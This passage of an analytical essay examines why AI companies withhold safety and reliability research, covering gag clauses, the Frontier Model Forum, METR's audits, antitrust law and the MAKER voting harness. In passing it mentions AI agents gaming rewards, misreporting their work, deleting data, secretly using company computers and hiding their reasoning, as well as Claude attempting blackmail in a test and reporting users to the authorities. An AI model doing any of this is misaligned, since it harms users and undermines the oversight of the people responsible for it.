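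Some companies have also restricted criticism. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. In June, a group of current and former staff at several AI companies published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public about AI. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to a Guardian article that Currier excerpts on a copyright blog. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

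A similar dispute broke out at DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from his 2024 agreement. Current staff in Britain then found it in their own contracts, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifetime part from new contracts but not from existing ones.

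British law already makes part of the clause void. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer can't use a contract to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health and safety, or a similar failure. But a worker has to be confident enough of this protection to risk a lawsuit. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* also reports the remark. California has gone further for AI. Since January 2026, its law on frontier models has forbidden developers to punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities.

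All these protections cover warnings and do little for someone who wants to share a technique. Suppose a DeepMind engineer knows a checking procedure that would stop other companies' agents from deleting databases. The law probably protects her if she tells a regulator that Google's own agent endangers people. But if she posts the procedure online, she has given away a trade secret and can't point to any wrongdoing by Google that would excuse it. So even with strong whistleblower laws, the company decides whether to publish a method.

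### OpenAI's staff disagree about what stays unpublished

The best evidence about unpublished safety work at OpenAI comes from people who have worked there, and their accounts don't fully match. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left, wrote in July 2025 that many people at OpenAI worked on safety but most of their work was never published. He thought the company should release more of it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied in an online discussion that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

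Both can be right, because they were talking about different work. French-Owen had mostly seen people working on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Suppose OpenAI has 100 safety projects, ten of them on existential risk. If it publishes eight of those ten and 20 of the other 90, it has published most of its existential risk research but only 28% of its safety research. Gao drew a similar distinction when he said the unpublished work is usually practical.

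Reliability techniques are mostly on the practical side too, so French-Owen's account is the more relevant one here.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI discourages certain papers. Gao said he had never met resistance to publishing research that draws attention to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had met it on several projects. Gao then acknowledged that he had probably been lucky and was unusually willing to ignore incentives, and that people he trusts had told him of others whom the company had blocked. After that concession, Adler's experience looks more typical, though neither man could say how often it happens.

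*On closed-door AI safety research* includes two further accounts from former OpenAI employees. A policy researcher said that getting permission to publish had become more laborious over the years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, had mostly been free to publish. The accounts may differ because the second describes an earlier period. The preference for problems with solutions is more worrying, because a description of how agents fail is often useful to other people long before anyone can fix the failure.

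Gao offered a more mundane explanation for the missing papers on practical risks. He guessed that OpenAI values putting work into products far more than writing it up. A researcher who expects a promotion for improving ChatGPT and nothing for publishing a paper has little reason to write one, even if no manager forbids it.

### Ideas travel, but not to everyone

The former member of the technical staff also said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. Researchers at different companies share friends and houses, and they change jobs. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory on Friday and join another on Monday. Their old contract still forbids them to take documents or reveal secrets, but they will remember which approaches failed.

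DeepMind has tried to slow the spread of its ideas through departing staff. Its contracts in Britain include non-compete clauses and long notice periods, which in some cases leave a developer paid but idle for up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. Nando de Freitas, who used to work there, advised people not to sign these contracts. A year is twice as long as the embargo on papers, so DeepMind may be keeping what its staff know from competitors for longer than it withholds its papers.

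Secrecy does less to slow AI development when research spreads informally, because the large developers hear the gossip. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, that gossip probably doesn't reach laboratories in China. It also seldom reaches universities in other countries or small companies that build agents for hospitals, so they often don't learn of a method that the large developers already know.

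### The costs for outsiders

The post calls it "safety hoarding" when a company's leaders hold back important safety research for commercial reasons. Its author doesn't blame the researchers and admits that much of the argument is speculative. The costs it lists would arise whatever the motive, though, because outside researchers can't use unpublished work, whether a lawyer blocked the paper or nobody had time to write it.

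Secrecy can lead companies to duplicate each other's work. Suppose five companies need the same fix for agents that misreport what they have done, and each would take six researcher-months to develop it. Working separately would take them 30 researcher-months in total. If the first to finish publishes the fix, and each of the others needs one researcher-month to adapt it, the total falls to ten. The 20 researcher-months saved could go into other safety problems or into making agents more capable, so publication helps safety most when the researchers it frees keep working on safety.

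Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing. If companies have privately solved four out of ten open problems, an academic who picks one at random has a 40% chance of spending a year on something already solved. Academics may also avoid an obvious problem because they assume a company is working on it, when nobody is. A company could prevent much of this by publishing a list of the topics it has covered, without results or methods. The list would reveal something, since Conjecture considered even its interest in a technique worth hiding, but far less than a paper would.

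Academic work that unknowingly repeats DeepMind's can still be useful. The post's author concedes that a public version of a private result makes the technique available to every company, and that a different experimental setup tests whether it really works.

The most serious risk of secrecy is that one company may release a dangerous model although another knows how to make it safe. For example, a company's agent could lose customers' data because of an error that a competitor fixed months before. The author adds that it would be even worse if a company with low standards won the race to build powerful AI without the best safety methods. The author also says that there are no strict safety rules yet, so careless companies can operate without these methods. If there were such rules, one could argue that it would be good if only the most careful company could meet them.

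A commenter on the post pointed out that companies have little commercial reason to hide work on the largest risks. A customer who buys from a slightly more dangerous laboratory bears little of the extra danger to humanity, much as a company bears little of the damage from its own carbon emissions. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but few will pay more for a lower chance of extinction. The author replied that the largest risks often overlap with the problems customers pay to avoid, since an agent that secretly uses a company's computers for its own tasks is a bad sign for the future and also costs the company money now.

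If the commenter is right, reliability techniques are among the safety results that companies are most likely to hoard. They are also the easiest to justify hoarding, because companies can point to the risk of speeding up capabilities. Another commenter thought companies would be reluctant to publish research on scalable oversight for the same reason. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at a task, and the commenter believed it was a large part of the companies' safety work.

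### Innocent explanations and possible benefits

Writing a good paper takes a lot of work, as the post's author points out, and companies that worry about their reputation may set a high standard for what they publish. Their researchers may apply a method to the next model before describing it to anyone else. Much reliability work also consists of small repairs to prompts, tools and test environments, and an engineer who has made 50 of them may not think any one deserves a paper.

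Companies could deal with some of this with little effort by publishing short, rough notes, as the author suggests. Such notes would suit reliability techniques well, because other people can quickly test whether a prompt or a check works for them.

Researchers also have good reasons to keep some results private. A working method for getting past a public model's safeguards would help criminals immediately. An alarming early result may turn out to be a mistake, and a few false alarms could make people ignore a true one. The researcher Alex Turner has warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model trained on texts that say AI systems deceive people becomes more likely to do so. Turner still doesn't want people to stop writing about such risks, because a few more texts make little difference among trillions of words, and developers can filter their training data.

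Companies will also publish fewer honest reports if those reports mainly bring bad headlines. After Anthropic reported that Claude had attempted blackmail in a test, and had contacted the authorities about users it thought were doing wrong, one reader complained that newspapers had vilified the only company that published such findings. Another reader thought Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a feature, until a third pointed out that the company's report called the extreme cases concerning.

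The post also considers whether hoarding safety methods might do some good. A company that can't copy its competitors' methods has to build its own safety team, which may understand the methods better and takes staff away from capabilities. This works poorly for reliability techniques, because a team that reinvents a way to halve an agent's errors is also doing capability work. The post also suggests that small public failures create pressure for better rules. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which would not have happened if xAI had successfully used other companies' safety research. That failure mostly embarrassed xAI, but an agent that destroys a customer's records harms someone who had no say in the experiment.

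### What carmakers' engineers said about crash data

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. They rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes, although sharing them could make everyone's cars safer. To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of these companies who worked with such records.

*On closed-door AI safety research* draws on findings from interviews in which people regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company an edge. One interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. Interviewees also worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how its models work. Another found it absurd that so many cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

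Twelve interviews can show that a motive exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is or how many crashes it causes. The comparison with AI agents also has limits. Safety knowledge is extremely valuable to a driverless car company because customers already worry about unsafe cars and the company has to convince regulators that its car is safe before it can carry passengers without a driver, whereas a company can sell an unreliable agent today. Crash records are also expensive to collect and hard to recreate, while a competitor may be able to guess a reliability technique from one sentence.

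Sandhaus and colleagues suggest dividing knowledge into tiers, so that companies share what is essential for safety and keep private what makes their designs competitive. They also propose helping companies with the cost of collecting data and using universities as intermediaries. Tiers would work for lists of agent failures, which resemble crash records, but they would not settle whether to publish a technique that halves errors, since it is both essential for safety and a competitive advantage.

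The car industry's most notorious scandals are a poorer comparison. General Motors knew about an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, but waited a decade to recall about 2.5 million vehicles. It eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. GM was hiding a defect in its own product, whereas a company that withholds a reliability technique is keeping back a fix that others could use in theirs. The closest parallel at DeepMind would be suppressing a study of Gemini's failures, not embargoing a training method.

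### Why counting papers is not enough

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony, and the post's author would like someone to measure how each company's rate of publishing safety papers has changed. That would help, but a simple count could easily mislead. Suppose DeepMind finishes 100 strategic papers a year at a steady rate and begins to hold each for six months. About 50 fewer papers appear in the first six months. After that, DeepMind releases as many papers each month as it finishes, so the annual count returns to 100 even though every paper is still six months late. The hundreds of papers DeepMind publishes each year are therefore consistent with the embargo.

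The age of the experiments would be more informative, and it can be estimated because papers on language models usually name the models they tested. If the models tested in DeepMind's 2026 papers are ten months old on average, up from four months in its 2024 papers, the gap between a model's release and the paper has grown by six months. Comparing this with university papers over the same period would help to rule out slower journals or conferences as the cause. This method would still miss papers that were never published, which only someone with inside access could count. The post suggests having auditors count them under a confidentiality agreement.

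Duplication is even harder to measure, because no one can see that two secret projects were the same until both are public. In one documented case, two groups working on inoculation prompting found out about each other before publishing. If both had been under an embargo, they might never have found out.

### The distance between internal and public models

By late 2026, secrecy covered whole models as well as papers. On 24 November, Mills's report for Axios described unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI that many employees thought too powerful to release safely. These systems are far more capable than the public versions, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. One of them, a research version of Claude, reportedly helped an Anthropic mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

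The companies' sources also disagreed about the remedy. Some thought better techniques could solve the control problems, and others wanted training to stop. Yeni Şafak notes that they were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face had already shown this, since it began in one of OpenAI's tests.

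Outside researchers get access to both models and papers late. Suppose a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and time horizons double every seven months. The public agents that an academic can test then have about 55% of the time horizon of the company's internal ones. If a paper about the private model is embargoed for six months, the agents it describes also have about 55% of the time horizon of the company's internal ones when it comes out. Methods that work on older agents may not work on newer ones, particularly if newer agents have learned to hide their reasoning.

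The reports rely on anonymous sources and give no figure for the actual gap. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* doesn't mention any executive responding to the employees' fear that profit would come before safety. Only the companies could replace these impressions with measurements, and OpenAI had published some measurements two days earlier.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining scores

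On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay with figures that companies usually keep as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The figures measure how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on.

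The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, it is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a score of L means that the model gave the right token a probability of e^(−L) on average (strictly, as a geometric mean).

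| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

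Small steps in probability correspond to sizable differences in ability. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

OpenAI's chief scientist wanted companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that none would cross until they could monitor AI systems better. One possible condition for crossing it was a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the essay announced no agreement or binding rule, and that 0.68 to 0.70 was a forecast, not the proposed limit.

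Pachocki admitted that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The Financial Times attributed the opposite reasoning to DeepMind. OpenAI limited what it gave up by disclosing measurements but not methods. Competitors learn that pretraining improved steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, but not how to repeat the improvement. As with o1, that knowledge may still encourage others to spend more on the same thing.

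It will be hard to turn the scores into a limit. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change a model's score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the first model scores 0.90 and the second 1.00. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this problem. But companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI can't hand its private code to competitors. An independent evaluator could keep a secret test text for all the companies.

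Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure but objects that perplexity misses at least half of what makes models better. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might partly be an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

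Most reliability techniques fall into the gap that Mowshowitz points out. Inoculation prompting, better rewards and a harness that checks an agent's work don't change the pretraining score. A company could stay below a perplexity limit and still double the length of the tasks its agents complete, without telling anyone how. Outsiders would need other measurements to see that, such as the internal agents' pass^k scores. OpenAI could publish those scores on the same terms, keeping the methods private.

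## Sharing with a few: the Frontier Model Forum and METR's 2026 risk report

By 2026, AI companies were using two forms of restricted sharing. Six large American developers exchange warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and four of them have let METR study their unreleased models and report on the results. Neither arrangement was designed to pass on reliability techniques, but a researcher who wants to share a technique without publishing it has few other examples to copy.

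### What the Forum's members agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year settling the scope with the members' experts and lawyers. They had also tried simpler ways of sharing information. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify the researchers at other companies who needed to know.

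The agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission | Likely attackers and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action |

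Recipients may use the information only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, such as improving safeguards, testing models and doing safety research. One is "safety-specific" model development, which includes generating training data to close a known safety gap.

The Forum has set up a confidential system to get the information to the teams that build safeguards. The Forum's public documents give little idea of how an item gets from one company's researchers to another's. In *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also found the details of the system's implementation and use unclear.

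### Whether a method would qualify

The wording leaves some room for methods. An agent that cheats on its tasks arguably has a flaw in its "intended functionality". The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 also reported that members had shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as jailbreaks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had recommended that developers tell each other about both risks and their measures against them.

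A member could therefore probably use the agreement to send the others a fix for reward hacking. A rule that stops agents from deleting files without permission would be harder to justify sending, because the Forum intends the agreement for dangers to national security and public safety, and deleting files rarely endangers either. A training change that halves errors on every kind of task fits the agreement least, because it isn't a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability, although it could strengthen a dangerous capability.

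The limits on use would also be hard to apply. A company that receives a list of jailbreaks can block them, and the list has few other commercial uses. But if the company trains its next model with a fix for reward hacking, the model will cheat less and may also complete more tasks, as in the earlier example where honest successes rose from 40 to 50. A contract can't allow the company to reduce cheating this way butforbid the improvement in performance that comes with it. The members would have to accept the commercial gain or not share such fixes.

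### The first year of sharing

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could help either a researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many items the six companies exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum could publish a yearly count of the items shared in each category, and how many led a recipient to change something, without revealing any jailbreaks.

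In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. There is a safety reason for this, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. There is also a commercial reason, since unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, by US officials' estimate.

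Sharing is an easy decision for companies when it protects all of them against a common rival. Deciding whether to share a reliability technique is harder, because the company that shares it loses its lead over the other five.

A company would lose less by sharing a warning about faulty training environments. Anthropic could have sent one through the Forum in April 2026, when it froze its own environments, and avoided the embarrassment of a public announcement. The Forum's account of the first year, published on 12 May, doesn't mention such a warning, though it doesn't describe any individual item.

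### What competition law allows

Competitors who discuss their products risk breaking competition law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law in the United States, said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as an attack's signature or a defence against it. They distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans.

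Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI. It treats exchanging vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques as similar to sharing information about cyber threats, and discussing model capabilities, release dates or investment in training as closer to violating antitrust law. The Forum's third category covers capabilities, and the antitrust risk may be one reason it is limited to dangerous ones.

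A reliability technique could be a defence, such as a check that catches instructions hidden in a web page, or part of the product's design, such as a training method that makes an agent finish more work. Giving rivals a better method normally increases competition, so sharing is unlikely to be the main legal problem, but the conditions attached to it might be. If six companies agreed to share a technique and keep it from a seventh, the seventh could complain that they had shut it out. If the six also agreed to wait for a safety test before using the technique, they would be coordinating their product releases.

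Critics have already made the first kind of complaint about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations exclusive access to a powerful model so that they could look for security flaws. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law.

American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption for AI safety. The question became urgent in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq also reports that Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern.

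Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One doubted that courts could weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because it would lead to unsafe buildings.

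For now companies have little official guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central reported, after a public consultation closed in May 2026, that the guidelines had not been replaced. An older law on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Forum members that wanted to add reliability techniques to their agreement could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which would state whether the department intended to challenge the plan.

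Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Sharing techniques is very different from slowing down, but the case gives company lawyers another reason to keep any agreement narrow.

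### How METR handled the companies' secrets

The Forum's members share information with competitors. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies instead gave information to METR, an outside evaluator, which published part of it. METR had announced in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that it planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

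The work had four stages:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have facts removed or made anonymous.
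4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

The last stage gave METR more independence than it had under earlier agreements, which required it to submit some of its reports for approval. This didn't extend to all of METR's work, since OpenAI still had the right to review METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol the following month.

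The public report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, METR judged nothing the companies had removed to be important to its conclusions. Without this statement, readers could not tell whether they were missing a minor detail or the most alarming evidence. They still have to trust METR's judgement, which it admits was subjective. METR did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details because it did not consider them important enough. When the same team redacted its 2023 report on its own agents, it chose what to remove itself.

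The companies could also leave the project silently at any time before they approved the release of their information. Suppose five companies join such a project and one quits after reading an unflattering private report. The public report will describe only the other four, and readers won't know that the worst result is missing. METR could prevent this by announcing the participants at the start, but some companies might then refuse to join.

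METR accepted these terms because it needs the companies' cooperation. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Money is a smaller problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, but donors can't give it access to unreleased models. The companies still seem willing to provide that access after the first report, since METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

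A company could use a similar arrangement to show that a reliability technique works while keeping the technique secret. METR would run the company's agent with and without the technique, look for cheating, and publish the difference in success rates. This would provide the outside check that secret methods usually lack. It would not make any other company's agents safer, because METR could not share the method. Competitors would also learn from the published result that there was something worth looking for, as they did from o1's scores.

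### Legal duties cover risks and safeguards

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, makes some disclosure compulsory. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Publishing safety policies was already common practice, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so.

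The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more technical detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, covering the serious risks and the company's measures against them. Companies may publish only a summary, or nothing if publication isn't needed to deal with the risks.

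Both regimes let companies protect trade secrets in what they publish. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years.

These duties apply to a reliability technique only if a company relies on it to control a serious risk. Even then, the company could probably meet California's requirements by disclosing that an automatic check reviews its agents' actions, without explaining how the check works. The AI Office might learn more, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential. Neither regime requires a company to share a method with its competitors. METR doesn't ask for this either in its June 2025 proposals. Its *Featured Research* describes them as areas for risk transparency and technical questions that a developer could answer.

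Stricter reporting duties could reduce voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will tell each other less if doing so can oblige them to report to a regulator. It told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it stays out of mandatory incident reporting. The incentive is real, although the argument also suits companies that would rather not report anything. A company that has to file a report on every near miss also has a reason not to look for near misses. The Forum sensibly proposes that regulators require reports only of clearly defined serious incidents and that companies discuss the smaller ones among themselves.

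### Who would benefit from a shared technique

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. These criteria exclude universities and nearly all small companies. The board consists of one executive from each of the six members. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, but it will start with other frontier AI companies, so a firm that builds agents for hospitals could wait a long time to be included.

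That firm might still benefit without hearing of the technique. Suppose 80% of the world's agents run on the six members' models, but the members built the harness for only 30%. If one member shares a training method and all six use it, 80% of agents make fewer errors, including those that customers built themselves. A change to the harness reaches only 30%, unless the members pass it on to their customers. Sharing with a few large developers therefore spreads the benefits of a training method much more widely than those of a harness change.

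Restricted sharing does much less to limit the capability externality. The Forum's six members include the companies best able to use more reliable agents to build the next generation of AI. Suppose that publishing a technique would prevent 100 accidents, and that sharing it with only the six would prevent 80 but cause 90% as much acceleration. Compared with publishing, restricted sharing would then allow 20 more accidents, but it would cause 10% less acceleration and may prevent some misuse. This is worthwhile if criminals could do a lot with the method. If the main worry is faster AI development, restricted sharing achieves little, and it also widens the six companies' lead over everyone else.

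Leaks reduce the protection against misuse. If 30 people at each of the six companies know a secret, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it, Conjecture's calculation gives only a 16% chance (0.99¹⁸⁰) that nobody leaks it. Evaluators are also targets. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

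Different material can go to different recipients. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed three tiers for information about tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. A group with a reliability technique could similarly publish the failures the technique prevents, give the method to developers and evaluators, and withhold any details that would mainly help an attacker get around it.

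A safety group that is not a member can't use the Forum's agreement to do this. It could write to each company separately, but it would need its own contracts to limit what the companies did with the method, and a small non-profit would struggle to enforce one against Google. It would do better to go first to an evaluator that sells no agents, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, which could test the method and help decide whether any developer should have it. If they decide to share it, the group should tell all the chosen developers on the same day, so that none gets a head start.

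## One decision worked through: a voting method that removes errors

A safety group has to compare all four options, from publishing a new technique to keeping it internal, before it approaches an evaluator or anyone else about it. MAKER is a good technique to try this on, because its inventors published it in full and anyone can calculate its effect on errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small, cheap language model used MAKER to complete more than a million steps in a row without a mistake. Nearly all of the inventors work at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company. They had no reason to hesitate over publishing the method, but a safety team might have hesitated if it had found the method first.

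### Small steps, votes and discarded answers

MAKER is a harness with three parts. It first splits a task into the smallest possible steps and makes a separate model call for each one. Each call includes only the information needed for its step, so a long record of earlier work can't cause errors.

The harness then prompts the model for the same step several times and counts each response as a vote for the answer it gives. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the harness accepts an answer if the first three responses agree, but if they split two to one, it keeps sampling until one answer leads by three.

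The harness also discards suspect responses, those that run too long or use the wrong format, before it counts the rest. Developers usually repair a badly formatted answer, for example by adding a missing bracket. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that when a model gets the format wrong, its reasoning has often gone wrong earlier, so they discard the answer and ask again.

### Why a few votes are enough

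Suppose a model answers a step correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a vote, because different wrong answers would split the incorrect votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If every vote in it is swapped, the sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped version. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so these are also the odds that the vote picks the right answer. The probability that a step fails is therefore

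1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

which agrees with the formula that Meyerson and colleagues take from the theory of gambling. The whole task succeeds only if no step fails.

At 99% accuracy, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1. With k = 3, they rise to 99³, or 970,299 to 1. A task of 1,048,575 steps would then have 1.08 failed steps on average and succeed about 34% of the time. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the task succeeds 99% of the time. Without voting, the probability of success would start with more than 4,500 zeros after the decimal point.

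| Accuracy of one answer | Task success, k = 2 | Task success, k = 3 | Task success, k = 4 | Smallest k for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 8 |
| 99% | About 0 | 34% | 99% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3 |

The required margin k grows slowly as tasks get longer. At 99% accuracy, a task of a trillion steps would need k = 7. Each step takes roughly k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 for k = 4 at 99% accuracy. The harness therefore turns near-certain failure into near-certain success with about four times as many calls. It can make most of those calls at the same time, so the task doesn't take four times as long.

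Voting works this well only because the steps are so small. If each call had to complete 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and the harness would hardly ever get two matching correct answers.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier study, the leading models of 2025 handled five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

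Each call gave the model the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for finding the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which the harness passed to the next call. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to know how long a model could follow clear instructions without making a mistake.

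The researchers first tried several models on a random sample of steps, then used each model's error rate and price to project the cost of the full task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest proprietary model, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. More advanced reasoning models weren't worth their price even assuming they never made a mistake, because the harness still had to call the model for every move. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost overall, but its hosting service was less dependable.

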